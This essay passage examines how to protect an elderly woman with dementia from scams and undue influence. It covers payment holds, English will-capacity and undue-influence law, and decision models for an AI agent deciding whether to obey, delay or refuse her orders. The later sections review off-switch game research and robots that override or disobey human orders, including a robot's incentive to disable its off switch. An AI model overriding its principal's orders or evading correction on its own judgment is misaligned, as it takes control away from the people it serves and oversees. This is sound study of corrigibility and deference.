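| FINRA Rule 2165 as proposed in August 2026 | The same belief; for each added extension, no response yet from the authority | 145 business days |
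| FINRA Rule 2166 (proposed) | Reasonable belief in fraud against any adult customer | 10 business days |
| Texas bank holds | Suspected exploitation of a vulnerable adult | 10 business days, plus up to 30 at an investigating agency's request |
| UK regulations of 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | End of the fourth business day after the order |
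| Singapore restriction order | Police judgment that the order is necessary to protect a likely victim | 180 days |

The Singapore police have used the power rarely. By 15 February 2026 they had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs's *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, and two had reached the limit of five extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests.

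These numbers are too small to show whether the orders work. For the two people whose orders ran out, six months may have been enough to free them from the scammer's influence, or they may have paid him soon after the orders ended. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. A dozen orders can explain little of that decline. The police credit other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta against impersonation scams.

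### Reimbursing the victim

A government can also let the payment go ahead and make someone else bear the loss. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers tricked by fraudsters into sending money through Faster Payments, the main system for instant domestic transfers. The sending and receiving firms share the cost equally. When the scheme began, the limit was £85,000 per claim, and a bank could deduct up to £100.

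A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example one who took very little care and ignored a specific warning. It can't refuse on this ground, or make the deduction, if a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect herself from that scam. A diagnosis alone isn't enough, but Ruth would have a strong case if dementia kept her from remembering or applying the warning. She would then get her money back even though the bank had warned her and she had insisted on paying.

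The rule gives banks a financial reason to check vulnerable customers' payments more carefully. It also protects Ruth without anyone overriding her decision in advance. But it would not have helped the Philipps, whose money went abroad, and it does not cover cash. American law offers much less protection, because federal rules on electronic transfers mainly cover payments the consumer didn't authorise. A victim who makes the payment herself usually has no right to a refund.

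### What training bank staff achieves

AARP's free video course, BankSafe, trains bank staff to recognise signs of exploitation and intervene. About 1,500 financial institutions have used it, including the bank whose staff stopped the Rhode Island woman's withdrawal. Pamela Teaster, a researcher on elder abuse at Virginia Tech, analysed a six-month pilot at 82 institutions. Trained staff were much more likely than a control group to report suspected cases and to save customers money. According to AARP, they saved 16 times as much money as the control group.

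A result that large suggests the training is useful, but a few big transactions can dominate a dollar total. One stopped transfer of $250,000 counts for as much as 25 of $10,000. Staff who have just learned to look for exploitation will also report more transactions, including some innocent ones. To find out whether the training improves their judgment, a researcher would have to follow up both the transactions they reported and those they let through.

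The same caution applies to individual successes. Everyone at the Rhode Island branch had taken the course, but the manager also knew the customer personally, which may have helped. If so, a bank that trains its staff and then closes the branch may lose much of the benefit.

### Customers who are telling the truth

Any check on a payment that stops a coached victim also affects customers who are telling the truth. An honest buyer may lose a house because the deposit arrived a week late. A hold of 55 business days leaves a customer without their savings for 11 weeks. Almazora reports that Chris Iacovella, president of the American Securities Association, told FINRA that firms should be able to act on warning signs without putting blameless customers through "months-long freezes" or intrusive questions.

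The argument for accepting some of these drawbacks is that fraud losses are large and often permanent. According to Almazora, FINRA's filing cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud cost older Americans about $81.5 billion in 2024, including unreported losses. That is a reason to stop fraud, but whether a particular hold is justified depends on how often the suspicion is right and how much harm the delay does. The balance is different for a gift to a stranger than for a deposit on a house.

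Rule 2165 burdens older customers more than younger ones. A firm needs evidence of impairment before it can hold a 64-year-old's payment, but not a 65-year-old's. The firm must still reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the older customer, so it can't hold a payment just because she is old. But it may suspect exploitation when she makes an odd request that it would put down to bad judgement if her son made it.

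Limiting holds to people with a known impairment would remove the age cutoff but leave many victims unprotected. In the Rush experiment, most of the people who engaged with the fake agency without scepticism didn't have dementia. FINRA's proposed 10-day hold is fairer because it would apply to every adult. The much longer holds would still treat people aged 65 and over as a separate group.

### Why a hold suits deception better than a change of values

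A hold on the $18,000 doesn't override Ruth's aims. She wants to stay out of trouble, or to help the police, and the payment would do neither. The bank disagrees with her about whether the caller is an investigator, a fact someone can check during the hold by ringing the police on a number the caller didn't supply. If he is genuine, Ruth can help him next week, but if the bank pays a fraudster today, she will probably never get the money back.

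A hold on Ruth's taxi fares would achieve nothing comparable, because she knows where the taxi is going and what it costs, and the bank has no fact to check. After ten days she would ask again for the same reason, and the bank would have to pay or start another hold. Repeated holds would amount to the bank banning her outings because it disapproved of them. Delay would also do more harm here, because Ruth is 81 and has a progressive illness. If she misses a drive this summer, she may not be able to take it next summer.

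Critics can object that the distinction fails once Ruth has heard the warning, because she then knows that the bank thinks her caller is a fraudster and has decided that the bank is wrong. Adults are entitled to be wrong about facts. They give money to preachers who promise miracles and buy shares on a friend's tip, and a bank could block many such payments by claiming that the customer would not pay if she knew the truth. Facts and values can also be hard to separate, as when a lonely man half suspects that his online fiancée is lying but would rather pay her than lose her nightly calls.

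This objection is much stronger against a long restriction than a short one. For the first few days, Ruth's insistence is weak evidence of what she would decide for herself, because the caller is still coaching her and she has had no chance to check. Suppose that two weeks later she has had no contact with him, her daughter has shown her that no such investigator exists, and she still wants to pay. If she has capacity, the bank is no longer giving her time to think but overruling her, and it would need to defend that openly by pointing to the size of the loss. If she can't retain what her daughter told her, the bank should ask whether she has capacity instead.

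The argument also supports holding only the suspect payment. Singapore's banks say that more selective restrictions would require significant changes to their systems, and the government has decided not to prioritize those changes. If Ruth lived there under a restriction order, she would have to apply to the police for money for her drives to the coast.

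## Changing a will or giving property away

Ruth's will takes effect only when she dies, and until then she can revoke or replace it if she still has capacity. An agent therefore has more time to respond to her request about the neighbour than to an order to pay the "investigator". But any dispute over the will is likely to start after her death, when nobody can ask her what she wanted.

In England and Wales, a new will normally cancels the old one. If the new will is invalid because the person lacked capacity or someone coerced her, the old will stays in force. A court only has to decide whether Ruth's later will is valid, not whether her wishes at 74 were better than her wishes at 81.

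### The test for making a will

The usual test of capacity comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). John Banks believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him. He left his property to his niece, and the court upheld the will because his delusions had not affected his choice. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the official body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, sets out the test in four parts. The person must:

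- be able to understand that they are making a will, and its effect;
- be able to understand the extent of their property;
- be able to understand who has a claim on it, such as their children;
- have no disorder of the mind or delusion that impairs this understanding or influences their affections.

Ruth could know her daughters' names and still fail the third part if she could not see why they might expect to inherit, though she doesn't have to agree with them. The fourth part is harder to apply. A will that disinherits her daughters because dementia has convinced her they are stealing from her would probably fail, but simply growing fond of the person who brings her dinner isn't a symptom of dementia.

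The threshold is not high, according to the legal news site Today's Wills and Probate. It cites *Simon v Byford* for the rule that a person needs the ability to understand, not actual understanding. In that 2014 case, a woman with dementia had replaced a will favouring one of her sons with one that treated her four children equally. The Court of Appeal upheld the later will even though she had forgotten why she made the earlier one. Ruth could likewise make a valid new will without remembering why she once wanted her daughters to have the house, as long as she could understand the reasons if someone explained them.

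Judges set a low standard for the capacity to make a will because they value people's freedom to leave property as they wish. Blake Morgan's *Modernising wills law* quotes the Chief Justice in *Banks*, who trusted "the instincts, affections, and common sentiments of mankind" to distribute property better than fixed rules would. If a will looks rational and meets the formal requirements, anyone who challenges it must first produce enough evidence to cast doubt on the person's capacity.

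In England, the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity, uses a different test, set by the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, to decide whether a living person can make a will. The Law Commission wants to use the Act's test in every case. It expects the two tests to give different results only for people on the margins of capacity. The Act might require more of them in one respect, because they might have to understand the will's indirect consequences, but it might require less of someone whose illness has changed her feelings and values.

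That last difference could decide Ruth's case. Suppose dementia has made her care less about her daughters, but she understands what the new will does and can weigh it. She might fail the fourth part of the *Banks* test but pass the test in the Act. Choosing between the tests therefore depends partly on whether a value that came with an illness belongs to the person, which Jongsma and Sergeant disagree about.

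The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called it a serious mistake to apply the Act's test to wills people have already made. It also objected to a plan to drop the *Banks* test but explain it in the Act's official code of practice. It argued that the code should not use *Banks* if it is the wrong test, and that the law should keep it if it is the right one. The Commission answers that the old cases would still show what information a person needs to understand. That is reasonable for the first three parts of *Banks*, but it leaves the role of changed affections unclear.

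### Cancelling a will and signing one late

Revoking a will also requires capacity. A person can revoke a will by making a new one, by signing a witnessed document that cancels it, or by destroying it intending to revoke it. In *Re Sabatini* (1969), an elderly woman with dementia tore up her will. The court held that she lacked the capacity to revoke it, so it remained valid. If the neighbour persuaded Ruth to burn her will when she could not understand what she was doing, her daughters could still rely on a copy.

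A will is much harder to undo than an advance refusal of medical treatment. In *Re PW*, a confused patient's statement that she would accept blood helped invalidate her written refusal. If she had said just as casually that her children should not inherit, the remark would not have affected her will.

Someone may also have capacity when she gives instructions for a will but lose most of it before she signs. In *Parker v Felgate* (1883), a woman told her solicitor what she wanted in her will and then fell into a coma. Her doctor briefly roused her and asked whether she wanted another person to sign the will for her, and she said yes. The judge told the jury that the will was valid if she understood that she was making a will for which she had already given instructions, even if she could not follow each clause.

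The Law Commission's draft Bill would put this rule into statute. A will signed without full capacity would be valid if:

- the person had capacity when she gave the instructions;
- the will carries out those instructions, and they still reflect her intentions;
- when she signs, she understands that she gave instructions earlier and is now making a will.

These rules often keep an earlier wish in force, though not necessarily the oldest one. If Ruth told a lawyer in March, while she had capacity, that she wanted to leave the house to the neighbour, a will she signed in June could be valid even if her dementia had become much worse. Her wish from March would then prevail over the one she wrote down at 74.

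An agent who passes on Ruth's instructions could weaken her case. In *Battan Singh v Amirchand* (1948), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, said courts should apply the *Parker* rule with great caution if a layperson relayed the person's instructions to the solicitor. Ruth should tell the lawyer herself, preferably soon.

### Pressure on someone making a will

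A will is also invalid if someone coerced the person into making it. At present, the person who challenges the will has to prove that pressure forced the maker to make a will she did not want. Persuasion is lawful, and in *Hall v Hall* (1868) the judge accepted appeals to affection, gratitude and pity, and said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The neighbour could therefore remind Ruth every day how much she does for her without breaking this rule.

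Less pressure counts as coercion when the person is frail. In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), the judge said that just talking to a very sick person might tire her so much that she would agree to anything for the sake of quiet. In *Edwards v Edwards* (2007), the judge explained that a will may also fail if someone dishonestly attacks the character of a person who would otherwise have inherited. If the neighbour falsely told Ruth that her daughters were stealing from her, the outcome could depend on whether the neighbour believed it.

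*Coercive control*, published in Today's Wills and Probate, notes that lawyers generally consider undue influence very difficult to prove, and that nobody knows how many such claims settle before trial. The pressure usually happens in private, and the best witness, the person who made the will, is dead. Some challengers therefore argue that the person did not know and approve of the will's contents, even when their real complaint is coercion. A court that asked only whether Ruth had understood the will could miss the coercion.

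According to Mondaq's *The Law Commission's Recommendations On Bringing The Law On Inheritance*, the warning signs include:

- cutting the person off from relatives and friends;
- controlling her telephone or her visitors;
- insisting on being present when she talks to a lawyer;
- a radical change to the will in favour of someone who has only recently entered her life.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A housebound woman may ask her neighbour to answer the telephone, drive her to the lawyer and stay in the room because she is nervous. The agent should find out whether the neighbour will leave the room when asked.

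### Gifts during life

The neighbour might ask Ruth to give her the house now instead of leaving it to her in a will. Courts protect donors more strongly than people who make wills, because in some cases they presume that a gift resulted from undue influence. The recipient must then show that the donor made the gift freely.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the best-known example. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave about £7,000 to Miss Skinner, who ran it. The sisters could not seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's permission. The judges did not find that Miss Skinner had pressed her for the money, but they thought Miss Allcard had been entitled to undo the gifts when she left. She had made them under such strong influence and without independent advice. Most of the judges still refused her claim because she had waited about six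 years to bring it.

The House of Lords restated the rule in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. A challenger normally needs to prove that the donor placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. In a few relationships, such as solicitor and client, the court assumes the influence, but neighbours are not among them. Ruth's daughters would have to show that she relied on the neighbour in managing her affairs. The gift of a house, unlike a small present, would call for an explanation.

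Independent legal advice can help show that a gift was made freely, but Lord Nicholls pointed out in *Etridge* that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. He also said that a solicitor advising a wife in such cases should see her without her husband.

There are good reasons to treat wills differently from lifetime gifts. A donor who gives away her house loses her home, so such gifts are unusual. A legacy takes nothing from her while she is alive, and most people leave their property to those they trust most, who also have the most influence over them. Presuming undue influence in every such will would cast doubt on ordinary wills in favour of husbands, wives and children. On the other hand, a living donor can describe what happened to her, while someone who challenges a will usually has only circumstantial evidence.

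Making a large gift requires as much capacity as making a will. In *Re Beaney* (1978), a woman with advanced dementia transferred her house, her main asset, to one of her three children. The judge set the gift aside, holding that the understanding a person needs depends on how large the gift is compared with everything they own. So the neighbour could not avoid the *Banks* test by asking Ruth for the house during her lifetime.

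If Ruth has lost capacity, the Court of Protection can make a will or a gift on her behalf, in her best interests. A 2026 case that Ruck Keene and colleagues describe shows that the court will normally notify relatives who stand to lose as a result.

### The 2025 proposals on undue influence

The Law Commission concluded that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove. Under its proposed rule, a court could infer undue influence if a challenger produced evidence giving reasonable grounds to suspect it, unless the person defending the will showed that it probably had not happened. In deciding whether those grounds exist, the court would have to consider the suspected person's conduct when the will was made, any relationship of influence, and the surrounding circumstances.

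The proposal would leave the definition of undue influence unchanged, so persuasion would still be lawful. Courts would also keep some discretion, because the Law Commission's draft Bill provides that a judge "may" make the finding. The main advantage is that the neighbour, who knows best what happened in Ruth's kitchen, would have to explain it.

The rule could also harm honest carers, and those most likely to lose a legacy would be the ones who helped someone with no other visitors. Even after years of care, such a carer may be the only witness to the friendship and would find it hard to prove that she never pressed for anything. A lawyer's notes of a private conversation with Ruth would be much better evidence for the neighbour than her own word.

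None of this is law yet. The government welcomed the Commission's report on its publication in May 2025, and an agreed protocol required a full response by 16 May 2026. By late September, the government had published only a one-page statement, according to the National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026). It had repeatedly promised a response, and on 29 October the chair of a House of Lords committee asked the minister to explain the delay. There was still no full response as of 18 November, according to Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026). The firm warns that ministers may adopt only some of the recommendations, such as electronic wills or the change to the marriage rule, and that courts might then not get the new power to infer influence.

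### How marriage can cancel a will

Marriage is an exception to the rule that a person needs capacity to revoke a will. In England and Wales, marrying or entering a civil partnership automatically cancels any earlier will, unless the person made it with that marriage or partnership in mind. If the person makes no new will, the estate passes under the intestacy rules. At the rate set in July 2023, a widower whose wife had children would take the first £322,000 of her estate and half of the rest. From an estate of £400,000, he would get £361,000 and the children would share £39,000.

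Marrying takes less capacity than making a will. *Till Death Us Do Part* (Kertesz, Swinhoe-Standen and Bird, 2026) describes a recent decision on what a person must understand about marriage. The person has to recognise that two people are committing to join their lives, want others to recognise that status, and understand that marrying and ending a marriage are formal processes. They don't have to know what they own or who might expect to inherit it. Someone can therefore cancel their will by marrying when they are no longer able to make another.

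In a predatory marriage, someone marries a vulnerable person for their money. Mondaq's *Predatory Marriage And The Case For Reform* describes the best-known English case. Doctors diagnosed Joan Blass with vascular dementia in 2011. In October 2015, without telling her family, she married Colman Folan, who was 24 years younger. The marriage revoked her will. She died five months later, aged 91.

According to Mondaq's *Marriage And The Revocation Of Wills*, a marriage without capacity is valid until a court annuls it, and it still cancels the person's earlier will. Proving that the person could not consent to the marriage therefore may not save the will. A registrar who meets the couple briefly may not notice dementia or fear, and relatives often find out about the marriage too late to do anything.

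The Law Commission recommends abolishing automatic revocation. It found that most people don't know about the rule, so many revoke their wills without meaning to. It also thinks spouses have enough protection without the rule, because a widow or widower left out of a will can ask a court for reasonable financial provision. The drawback is that an honest spouse may have to go to court after a late marriage because nobody updated the will. That seems less serious than letting a secret wedding disinherit a family, especially since a couple can change the old will if both have capacity.

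The change would protect only people who already have a will, and about 22% of those aged 65 and over do not. A predator could also persuade his new wife to sign a will in his favour. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that on 30 June the minister, Sarah Sackman, called the proposal on marriage "well evidenced" but promised only to consider it carefully.

### Ruth's request for a new will

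Ruth has asked her agent to draft a will in the neighbour's favour. The agent should not draft one from that request alone, but it can help her to make a will that a court would uphold. It may:

- record her exact words, the date, and who was with her;
- ask open questions, such as what she would like to happen to the house and why;
- find her existing will and a list of what she owns, so that a lawyer can discuss both with her;
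- arrange for her to see a lawyer whom neither the neighbour nor her daughters chose;
- arrange an assessment of her capacity to make this will;
- make sure the neighbour is out of the room when Ruth gives instructions and when she signs.

English lawyers follow a practice called the Golden Rule, under which a doctor should confirm the capacity of an elderly or seriously ill person who makes a will. The Law Commission considers the rule's guidance too limited and wants a detailed code of practice to replace it.

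The neighbour must not witness the will either, because under English law a gift to a witness fails even if the will is valid. The Commission would extend this rule to a witness's unmarried partner. Careful witnesses can't solve the whole problem, because they see Ruth sign but not what happened in the months before. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Witnessing wills and undue influence* found wide concern about pressure on vulnerable people but little support for the idea that stricter witnessing rules would deal with it.

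The agent may not choose who inherits, take instructions from the neighbour, or sign a will for Ruth under a power of attorney. It should not tell her daughters about the request without her permission, because they have a financial interest in the old will and might pressure her to keep it.

The agent also may not pretend to help Ruth while waiting for her to lose capacity. Delay can leave an old will in force, as it did in *White v Jones* (1995). A man had cut his two daughters out of his will after a quarrel. After they made up, he told his solicitors to prepare a new will leaving each daughter £9,000, but he died about two months later, before they had done it. The House of Lords made the solicitors compensate the daughters, but his instructions could not take effect as a will. If Ruth has really changed her mind, an agent who ignores her request would leave the house to people she no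 longer wants to have it.

Recording Ruth's words may matter more in future, because the Commission also wants courts to be able to treat an electronic document, video or sound recording as a valid will. The court would have to be satisfied that the record showed her genuine intentions, and that they had not changed by the time she died. She would still need to have had capacity and been free from undue influence. An agent that stored a remark like "she should have the house" without the rest of the conversation could mislead a court about whether Ruth had made a decision or was only thinking aloud. The neighbour could make a recording too, so the agent should note whether Ruth says the same thing when she is alone.

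### Mistakes about a payment and about a will

The agent can go wrong by helping with a request that isn't really Ruth's, or by blocking one that is. The harm from either mistake depends on what she has asked for.

| Request | If the agent wrongly helps | If the agent wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 to the "investigator" | The money is probably gone within days | If he is genuine, Ruth can pay him later |
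| Giving the house away now | Ruth may lose her home; a court may return it if the neighbour hasn't sold it | Ruth can give it later, while she has capacity |
| A new will | Ruth can replace it while she has capacity; her daughters can challenge it after her death | The old will stays in force, and Ruth may lose capacity or die before she can change it |

A payment to a stranger therefore calls for delay, while a change of will calls for prompt help with safeguards. Taking a few days to find a lawyer would do little harm to a woman in stable health, but a three-month delay could take away her only chance to make the will. If a capacity assessment leaves real doubt, the lawyer may still do better to prepare the will and record that doubt, because a court can reject a signed will after Ruth's death but can't uphold one she never signed.

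This reasoning depends on Ruth being able to undo a mistake. If she still relies on the neighbour for every meal, she may find it as hard to make another will next month as it is to refuse this one. Her daughters may also have to spend a large part of the estate on challenging the will. The agent could make it easier for Ruth to change her mind by finding her another source of meals before she signs, and by asking the lawyer to see her alone again a few months later.

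## Calculating when to obey, delay or refuse

An agent that holds back Ruth's $18,000 may be protecting her savings or interfering in her life, and it can't be sure which. It can still estimate how likely each mistake is and what each would cost. For this purpose, her order is evidence of what she wants, and the evidence may be strong or weak. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the order reflects Ruth's informed wish, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and nobody was pressing her;
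- L, the loss from carrying out an order she doesn't really want;
- C, the cost of blocking an order she does want;
- d, the cost of a delay;
- q, the chance that a check during the delay reveals the truth.

Obeying is a mistake only if Ruth doesn't really want the payment, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Refusing is a mistake only if she does want it, so its expected cost is pC. A delay costs d whatever happens. If the check reveals the truth, the agent then does the right thing at no further cost. If it doesn't, the agent has learned nothing and must take the cheaper of the other two options. The expected cost of delaying is therefore

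d + (1 − q) × the smaller of (1 − p)L and pC.

### Ruth's payment in figures

Suppose the agent gives the order a 90% chance of reflecting Ruth's informed wish, which is generous to a stranger who telephones and asks for money. All the figures here are invented. L is the full $18,000, and C is $2,000, for the trouble she would face if the investigator was genuine. A delay costs $50, and calls to the police and her daughter have a 70% chance of settling the matter. The expected costs are:

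- obeying: 0.1 × $18,000 = $1,800;
- refusing: 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800;
- delaying: $50 + 0.3 × $1,800 = $590.

Obeying and refusing have the same expected loss because p is exactly at the break-even point, L/(L + C). An agent that can't check should refuse this payment unless it is more than 90% sure Ruth really wants it. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the break-even point would be 50%.

The table shows what happens as p changes and the other figures stay the same.

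| p | Obey | Refuse | Delay | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $17,640 | $40 | $62 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | $16,200 | $200 | $110 | Delay |
| 0.5 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $350 | Delay |
| 0.9 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $590 | Delay |
| 0.99 | $180 | $1,980 | $104 | Delay |
| 0.999 | $18 | $1,998 | $55 | Obey |

Delay has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 3.6% and 99.6%, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p. The check doesn't have to be very reliable either. At a p of 90%, delay is worthwhile if the check has more than a 2.8% chance of working.

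The formula can overstate the value of a check because it assumes that a failed check gives no answer, whereas a coached victim may give a wrong one. If the check were right 70% of the time and wrong the other 30%, and the agent followed it, the expected cost of delaying would rise to $1,130, still well below $1,800.

The formula also uses the same q for honest and fraudulent requests, although honest ones are usually easier to confirm. Suppose a check settles 90% of genuine requests but only 30% of fraudulent ones. If it settles nothing, p falls from 0.9 to

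(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

and the agent should refuse. An investigator whom nobody can trace after a day of telephone calls is more suspicious than he was that morning.

An agent could also keep delaying until it knew the answer. If each check had an independent 70% chance of success, this would cost about $71 on average. But if the police and her daughter couldn't help on Monday, asking them again on Tuesday probably won't help either. The cost of waiting also tends to rise, since a genuine payment may have a deadline. This is one reason for a time limit on a bank's hold.

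### What the dollar figures leave out

Averaging counts a one-in-ten chance of losing $18,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,800. That may be reasonable if Ruth has $300,000. If she has $20,000 and needs it to pay for care at home, losing $18,000 could mean she loses her home as well, so L should be much higher than the payment. In Britain, her bank might have to reimburse her. L would then be small for Ruth, but the fraudster would still have the money and the banks would bear the loss.

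The cost of refusing is harder to put in dollars. Ruth may feel humiliated, stop trusting the agent, or hide her next payment from it. If the agent raised C to $18,000 to reflect this, refusing would cost $16,200 and the break-even point would fall to 50%. Delaying would still be cheapest at $590, unless Ruth resented the delay enough to raise d above $1,260. Whoever chooses these figures can greatly influence the result, and a daughter who expects to inherit has a reason to choose a high L.

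Treating orders as evidence also resembles the evidentiary view of autonomy, which Dworkin rejected. If Ruth has capacity and knows the facts, her order may bind the agent even if the expected harm from obeying is high. The agent can then use the calculation as a reason to question the order, but not as a justification for refusing it.

### Deferring to someone who may judge badly

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice for a robot that serves a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot considering an action that may be good or bad for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

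In Ruth's case, the proposed action is blocking her payment. On the figures above, the block has a 10% chance of saving her $18,000 and a 90% chance of costing her $2,000, so on average it gains nothing. If Ruth always judged correctly, she would allow the block when the caller was a fraudster and overrule it when he was genuine. The agent would then expect to gain $1,800 by leaving the decision to her.

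Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses, on average, by deferring to a perfectly rational human. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the action's expected benefit in cases where it is good and its expected harm in cases where it is bad. Both are $1,800 here, the same as the costs of obeying and refusing. Asking a perfectly rational Ruth would therefore be worth as much as a free check that always worked. The paper compares its result with the theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

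The value of deferring to a human depends on how well the human judges. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. If the human's choice has nothing to do with whether the action is good, deferring is no better than the robot's best choice on its own. Under the paper's assumptions, deferring can be the best option only if, on average, the human is more likely to allow better actions. A scammer can reverse that relationship. If he has told Ruth that the bank will try to stop her, she may resist a block most firmly when she most needs it.

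The paper's formula for human error also fits scam victims badly. In it, people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and a parameter called β sets how error-prone they are. With β at 2,000, Ruth would wrongly reject a block that saved her $18,000 about once in 8,000 times. In the Rush experiment, just over half of the people the fake agency reached engaged with it without scepticism. Scammers work hardest when the sum is large, so an agent that used this formula would defer to Ruth far too readily.

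*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) confirmed that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis treats an irrational human as someone who always picks the worse option. That is unrealistic for most people, though it fairly describes someone following a fraudster's instructions. In their model, the human reasons well but has limits, and the robot learns what she wants from her choices. They prove that such a robot can remain under human supervision only if it explicitly represents how unsure it is about her preferences. An agent that works with a single best guess about Ruth's preferences wouldn't meet this condition.

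Benavoli and colleagues also show how an agent can mistake difficulty choosing for mental decline. People sometimes can't rank two options because the options are too different to compare. If forced to choose, they may pick one today and the other next week, which looks irrational to a robot that expects a fixed ranking. Ruth may be unable to rank providing for her daughters against thanking her neighbour. If an agent made her choose on Monday and again on Friday, it could take two different answers as a sign of confusion, when the accurate answer both times was "I can't decide between them".

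### What the agent knows and Ruth doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

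| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of 1.75. So always deferring isn't necessarily best, even with a perfectly rational human. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less.

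Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This result is useful for the $18,000 payment, where the agent may know that the caller's number has appeared in fraud reports and Ruth knows what the caller said. She may be unable to retain or use what the agent tells her, but she can often answer questions. The agent may therefore learn more by asking whether the caller told her to keep the call secret than by asking whether she still wants to pay. The proof assumes a rational human, a single decision and free communication, so it doesn't justify overruling her once she has answered.

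The original paper mentions another limitation, which is that the human is the robot's only source of information. This matters a great deal for holds, because a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. An agent that delays Ruth's payment against her orders while it calls the police is doing something similar. To remain correctable, it would at least have to tell her about the delay, keep it short, and leave her a way to challenge it.

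### Learning what someone wants from their orders

An agent that has worked for Ruth since she was 74 has years of orders to learn from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses all the human's past orders to infer what she cares about. The second robot scores each action by adding up its features, such as cost or comfort, each weighted by how much it matters to her. It then takes the highest-scoring action, even if she ordered something else.

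If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that infers her preferences does better than one that simply obeys. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, so the robot's estimate of what she wants eventually becomes more reliable than a single order. But the robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them. A robot that always obeys does as well as possible only if the human never makes a mistake.

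The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose Ruth can spend nothing, $400 or $1,000 a month on taxis, and the agent scores the options only by their cost. Spending nothing scores best if saving money is good, and spending $1,000 scores best if spending money is good. Because $400 is never the single best choice, the agent would treat her order to spend that amount as a mistake, however often she repeated it, and would be too quick to overrule her.

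Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed blind obedience in the long run. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test for missing ones. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of the orders fit its own model. If too few fit, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

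They advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models of people improve. That carries little risk for the taxis, because a mistaken trip wastes one fare, but much more for $18,000 that Ruth can't get back. The method also depends on mistakes being random, but a scammer can cause the same mistake repeatedly. If Ruth ordered ten payments to the investigator, an agent learning from those orders would conclude that she wanted to support him. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites the 2017 paper and proposes a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, but it remains difficult to handle a person whose orders all contain the same error.

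### Preferences that change

Milli and colleagues also assume that what the human cares about stays the same. An agent that assumed this about Ruth would give her seven years of thrift more weight than her few months of outings. It would settle the conflict between her earlier and present wishes without anyone having argued that the earlier ones should prevail.

Healthy people change their answers too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. If Ruth changes her answer to a hard question once,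 that is therefore weak evidence that dementia caused the change.

The models trained on these answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for inconsistent people than for the most consistent group. The answers alone couldn't show why people had changed. Someone who used fewer facts in later sessions might have been tired, which would make the change noise, or she might have worked out what mattered to her, in which case a good agent should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Ruth's agent could likewise ask her why she wants to go to the coast.

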